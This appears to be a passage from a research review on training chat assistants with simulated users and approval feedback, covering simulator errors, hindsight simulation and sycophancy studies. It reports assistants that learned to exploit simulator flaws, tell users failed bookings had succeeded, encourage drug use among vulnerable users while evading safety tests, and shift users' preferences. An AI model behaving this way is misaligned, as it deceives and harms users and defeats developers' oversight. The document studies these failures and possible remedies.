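Reserved simulators can't reveal errors that they share with the training simulator. This may partly explain why, in Suh and colleagues' study, training with role-play looked useful when tested with unfamiliar simulators but not when tested with people. A reserved simulator also becomes less reliable the more the developer uses it, because testing 100 versions of an assistant and keeping the best also favors versions that benefit from the simulator's errors.

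### Limiting how far the assistant changes

If a simulator is accurate for the original assistant, the developer can keep the new one close to it. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new assistant's replies have moved from the old one's. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

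If the earlier questionnaire has a simulated score of 8 and an original share of 1%, and all other replies score about 0, its share rises to 97% with β = 1 but only to 7% with β = 4. The stronger penalty also limits real improvements. A rare reply whose score of 2 is accurate would become only about one and a half times as common.

The earlier argument about paired conversations also applies here. If the new assistant's replies differ from the old one's by at most 0.02 in total variation at each turn, its average score with real users can change by at most 0.1 over five turns. This bound holds however bad the simulator is, but it limits increases in the score as much as decreases.

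The GRPO method used in most of these experiments already limits the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. Baidu's researchers set the penalty to zero in their main training runs and did not compare different values, so we can't tell from their study how much a penalty would have helped.

Suh and colleagues propose limiting a different source of error by starting from part of a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns. With e = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 for two simulated turns and 0.5 for five. However, a short simulation may end before the answer to an assistant's question becomes useful, and so miss the benefit of asking it. Suh and colleagues have tested this proposal only by starting some conversations with a real user's opening message.

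### Stopping early

In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, a developer could have avoided the decline by stopping at the peak, but would have had trouble knowing when to stop because neither the training reward nor success with the training simulator showed that anything was wrong. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant until its average reward on validation conversations stopped rising. Under that rule, training ends when the assistant has learned all it can from the simulator and the judges, which may be well past the point where real users benefit most.

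Training can make an assistant worse even in a small number of steps. Wang and colleagues' assistant became a worse editor within 20 training steps, each of which used thousands of conversations. The developer needs to test the assistant at several points during training, using a measure independent of the simulator it trains on. A second simulator, kept out of training, can provide this cheaply, but the version it rates highest may not be the one real users prefer. None of these studies had people compare versions from different stages of training, so it is unknown how much early stopping would help users.

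### Refreshing the simulator with human data

The most fitting remedy is to let real users talk to the updated assistant, retrain the simulator on those conversations and then continue training the assistant. If the assistant has started to send questionnaires, the new data will show how people respond to them. Suh and colleagues recommend this but have not tried it, and they note that it brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid. They fine-tuned their simulator on human messages only once, so people's preference for the resulting assistant is not evidence that repeated updates work.

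Gul and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since they had to keep retraining the classifier that scored their simulator. They could produce new simulated conversations at almost no cost, but refreshing a user simulator requires new conversations with people. If those cost as much as the ones in *SimulatorArena*, about $6 each, five rounds of 500 would cost about $15,000.

It therefore matters which conversations the developer pays for. Dann and colleagues suggest deliberately searching for the simulator's exploitable errors. One program looks for behaviour that makes simulated and real results differ as much as possible, and the simulator then learns from new data on that behaviour. In simple control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Programs trained only in simulation then came close to the best possible real performance. The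 method would need changes for user simulators, because developers would not want to find the worst conversations by trying them on real users.

A safer version is to watch which kinds of reply become more common during training, especially those with the largest simulated gains. If questionnaires rise from 1% to 20% of opening replies, the developer can stop training and randomly give several hundred users either a questionnaire or a single question. The developer can then compare how many users leave in each group to see whether the simulated gain was real, and add the users' answers to the simulator's training data.

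## When the reaction is predicted correctly but approval is the wrong goal

If the scoring rule V rewards thanks and thumbs-up, an assistant will praise the meal-kit plan even with a perfect simulator, and the founder may then quit her job and lose her savings. More human data or more varied personas would not help, because the fault is in V.

The assistant could choose its reply by predicting her later judgement, such as whether she will be glad of the advice in a year, rather than her immediate reaction. Or it could predict her welfare, meaning how well her life goes. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, so the table uses one simple part of it, a secure income. The figures are invented.

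| Reply | Pleased now | Glad of the advice a year later | Secure income a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Question, then the main flaw | 55% | 70% | 65% |
| Praise, and "real founders never regret trying" | 85% | 75% | 30% |

An assistant that maximizes either of the first two columns sends the last reply in the table, which leaves the fewest founders secure. Many founders who receive it lose money but stay grateful, because the reply also changed the standard by which they judge it. Chat logs record little beyond the first column, so most simulators learn to predict only that.

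### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of where this can lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a good or bad rating. Training made the well-rated replies more probable and the badly rated ones less probable, and the researchers repeated the process over several rounds. They used four kinds of conversation:

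- therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and likes replies that encourage it
- booking: the assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and the user dislikes hearing about errors
- advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and if they do, they enjoy it and rate the assistant higher
- politics: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement

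Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

The researchers designed these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They concede that the advice conversations are unrealistic. The experiment does show what training does if some users are like this, and their number mattered very little. In a second version of the therapy conversations, only a minority of users rewarded encouragement. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes suggested independence. Even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the population,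 the assistant learned to encourage harm in their conversations and gave everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the notes did not mention gullibility.

A model trained for approval can gain from encouraging vulnerable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises approval from 0.3 to 0.9 among vulnerable users and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 among the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, average approval is 0.79 when everyone gets sound advice, 0.12 when everyone gets encouragement, and 0.80 when only vulnerable users get encouragement. Encouraging only vulnerable users raises the average by about 0.01 over sound advice for everyone, but it raises approval by 0.6 in each conversation with a vulnerable user. The model learns more slowly when such conversations are rare, but it still has an incentive to treat vulnerable users differently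 because it is trained on individual conversations.

For safety tests, developers need simulators that reproduce the real variety of users, but these simulators also let an assistant practise telling vulnerable people from others.

### Filters and tests that miss the harm

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the data safety examples. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. In another variant, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do.

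Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let this through because it looks like ordinary concern. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

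Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the harmful assistants about the same scores as the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour. The assistant's written reasoning was no better as a warning, since the assistant nearly always justified a harmful reply there as good for the user. To find the harm, a developer would have to examine conversations like those in training, separately for each kind of user.

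### What real approval rewards

The experiment had no human participants, but later studies of real chats found similar, less dramatic problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a public chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions largely agreed with the developers' main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model favoured flattery. Training an assistant on such predictions would give it little incentive to ask the founder about her two-year figure. The developers now use the predictions only as additional scores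 when ranking candidate replies.

A system that rewards longer conversations would favour messages expressing romantic interest, whether or not those messages cause the extra length. In chat logs from people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found a correlation: after such a message, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.

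Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. A classifier flagged conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

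The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. When users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, their conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more than average. Users chose whether to rate, and they rated whole conversations, so the ratings can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

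Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train on people's choices between replies and then use to score new ones. Using this model to pick the best of up to 32 replies had little effect on how common harmful replies were, although raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest a worse result. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on people's preferences did make assistants more sycophantic.

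### Judging advice after its outcome

If people rate harm lower once they notice it, a developer could show them the consequences before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this with simulated consequences. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, starts from what the user gains after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good the result is for her. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later results less weight. Let EU(s, z) be the expected value of U when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

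foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(· | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(· | w)

The foresight value uses b, the user's beliefs about the world after the conversation, so an assistant can raise it by making her believe something false. The hindsight value uses P, the prediction a separate world model makes from its own information, w. A false claim can still change what the user does, but it can't make the result look better once the world model's prediction is revealed.

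The main test was an online shop where a customer chooses one of three products, such as televisions, or buys nothing. The chatbot has access to eight features of each product, and the customer has to ask about them. She has one firm requirement, such as 3D playback, and may also want the lowest price. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price she paid. If the two televisions with 3D playback cost $1,475 and $1,807, buying the more expensive one scores 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82.

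Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and chose between the chatbots of two shops, either right after the conversation or after learning how its purchase had turned out. These choices served as training data for smaller chatbots. The simulated customer seems to have predicted people's reactions well: in all ten scenarios checked, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human judges. The table shows the results for a Llama 2 7B chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

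| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Feedback after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on the customer's immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the customer saw the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

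Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

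| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. Participants were not spending their own money and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so real shoppers might react more strongly or ask better questions. But the difference in utility depends on what people bought rather than how they felt about it.

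### Why a poor world model can still help, and where it can't

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence the world model's predictions. Suppose the world model predicts the wrong outcome 20% of the time, at random. A purchase worth 1 then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, and a purchase worth −1 scores −0.6. The good purchase still scores higher, and the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product. The experiment with the weaker world model fits this argument, since utility fell by only a third.

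The argument covers random errors better than systematic ones. If the world model wrongly predicts that every cheap television has 3D playback, the chatbot can earn high scores by steering customers towards cheap televisions, without influencing the world model's predictions. Independence removes the reward for deceiving the world model, but training can still exploit the simulator's existing errors.

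Unlike a television, the founder's company can also change because of what the chatbot says, since whether she runs a proper survey before resigning depends partly on the conversation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input to keep its prediction independent. In the founder's case, the prediction would then miss the main benefit of good advice, which is that she acts differently afterwards. But if the developer includes the conversation, an enthusiastic reply may lead a language model to predict a thriving company, much as technical language led a simulator to portray a health-coaching client as an athlete.

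The customer, too, sees only part of the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight says that only the $950 model qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and doesn't learn that she could have saved $180. Her true utility is 0.81, but her rating would not reveal the loss. The researchers also tested a version that shows the customer the full information. This is easy in an invented shop, but nobody can show the founder how her life would have gone if she had kept her job.

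Harm may also appear only after the period that hindsight covers. For example, a company that relies on customers staying for two years could look healthy throughout a single year of hindsight. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight over N steps leaves an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference in total value, where γ is the discount factor. With monthly steps, γ = 0.95 and a year of hindsight, the error could be as much as 0.95¹³, or about 51%, of that difference.

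### Less accurate assistants that people like as much or more

A shopper can check whether a television plays 3D films, but in many conversations users never receive such a clear correction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even when that made it less accurate. The fourth, the baseline, had no such instructions.

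On a test of factual questions in which a user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 81.9% accuracy, the baseline with 59.6%, the gently agreeable version with 44.7% and the strongly agreeable one with 8.7%. All four were about equally accurate on a general knowledge test without this pressure.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly agreeable one 4.47. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the baseline. Making the model more agreeable than the baseline, which already agreed with users often, did not raise ratings significantly. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the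 quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between versions.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, where there was often no correct answer, so their results don't show that people preferred false answers. The instructions also changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed. If so, better wording could close some of the gap in approval without losing accuracy. The study does show that a developer who selected assistants by these ratings would reject the one that best withstands pressure.

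Users can also approve of replies that don't benefit them over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found it more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

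*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar split in live conversations about personal conflicts. Sycophancy lowered people's willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51 points on the study's rating scale and raised their intention to use the assistant again by the same amount.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Later judgement is a better guide than immediate approval only if the assistant has not shaped the judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. They write θₜ for a person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the assistant's actions change it. The same event can then be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another, so a developer has to choose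 which one counts:

current self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

final self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H)

initial self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)

R is how good the event at time t is by the chosen standard, and H is the end of the period. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. If Bob's preferences at the time of each exposure determine its score, the total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so a system that looks far enough ahead converts him. If his final preferences determine every score, converting him has a positive score even after a single step, because the converted Bob approves of it.

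Scoring by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but it fails in other cases. A person who starts out as a believer would never get help to change his mind. Another character dreams of being a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Hindsight feedback comes close to scoring by the final self, because the person rating the outcome has been through the conversation. It exposes a false claim about a television, but it would not penalize an assistant that taught the founder to see the loss of a year's savings as proof of courage.

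Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives requires that the person would rate the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as having no assistant, in every state of mind they could reach. For Bob, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Asking the founder where her two-year figure comes from might meet it, because she could see the point of the question whether she later resigns or stays. Urging her to resign probably would not meet it.

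There is experimental evidence that brief conversations with an AI change whether people choose an AI or a person next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only if the conversations were personal.

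This isn't necessarily manipulation. Participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so many may have learned something true about it. The formal model can't settle the question, because Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe harmful influence in one story and welcome influence in another. But the finding makes it harder to use a user simulator as a world model. Over weeks of use, the assistant partly creates the preferences it is meant to predict, so a simulator trained on last year's users may be out of date because the assistant has changed what users prefer.

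### Tact and persuasion

An assistant still needs to predict reactions. If a third of founders close the window after blunt criticism, those founders never learn what is wrong with their plans. A considerate adviser also thinks about how bad news will affect the person hearing it, especially someone who is frightened or alone. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately seek affirming replies and say that these help. Others described becoming dependent on the validation. An assistant has to predict how a reply will affect a person before it can take either possibility into account.

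An assistant can settle the content of its reply first, then use such predictions to choose the delivery. It discards every draft that omits or misstates the problem with the two-year figure. From the rest, it picks the draft most likely to make the founder stay and think about the problem. Her predicted reaction then affects the wording and timing of the criticism, but can't remove it. The booking experiment shows the limit of this approach, since an assistant under pressure to please may find replies that meet the rule but defeat its purpose, such as one that mentions the flaw in passing in the middle of a page of praise.

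The same accurate predictions would also help someone sell the founder a bad loan. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) warns that better simulation of people's decisions could help systems manipulate vulnerable people, especially if their weaknesses are known. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on a mixture of long-term outcomes related to users' wellbeing, and acknowledges that the same method would also work for maximizing engagement.

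A useful test is whether a reply would still work if the founder knew why the assistant chose it. She would probably not mind learning that it had worded its criticism gently so that she would listen, but she would mind learning that it had left the criticism out because people like her give more thumbs-up to praise.

A developer can also measure more than approval. Before giving advice, the assistant could ask the founder what she wants from it and what would count as a good result in a year. The developer could randomly assign each founder one of several reasonable replies, then ask them a year later how they judge the advice and whether they got what they had wanted. If people are grateful for a reply that left them worse off by their own earlier standard, the reply may have changed that standard. With 200 founders per reply, the difference between two replies in the share of founders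 with a secure income would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The harder problem is that founders whose companies failed may be the least likely to answer.
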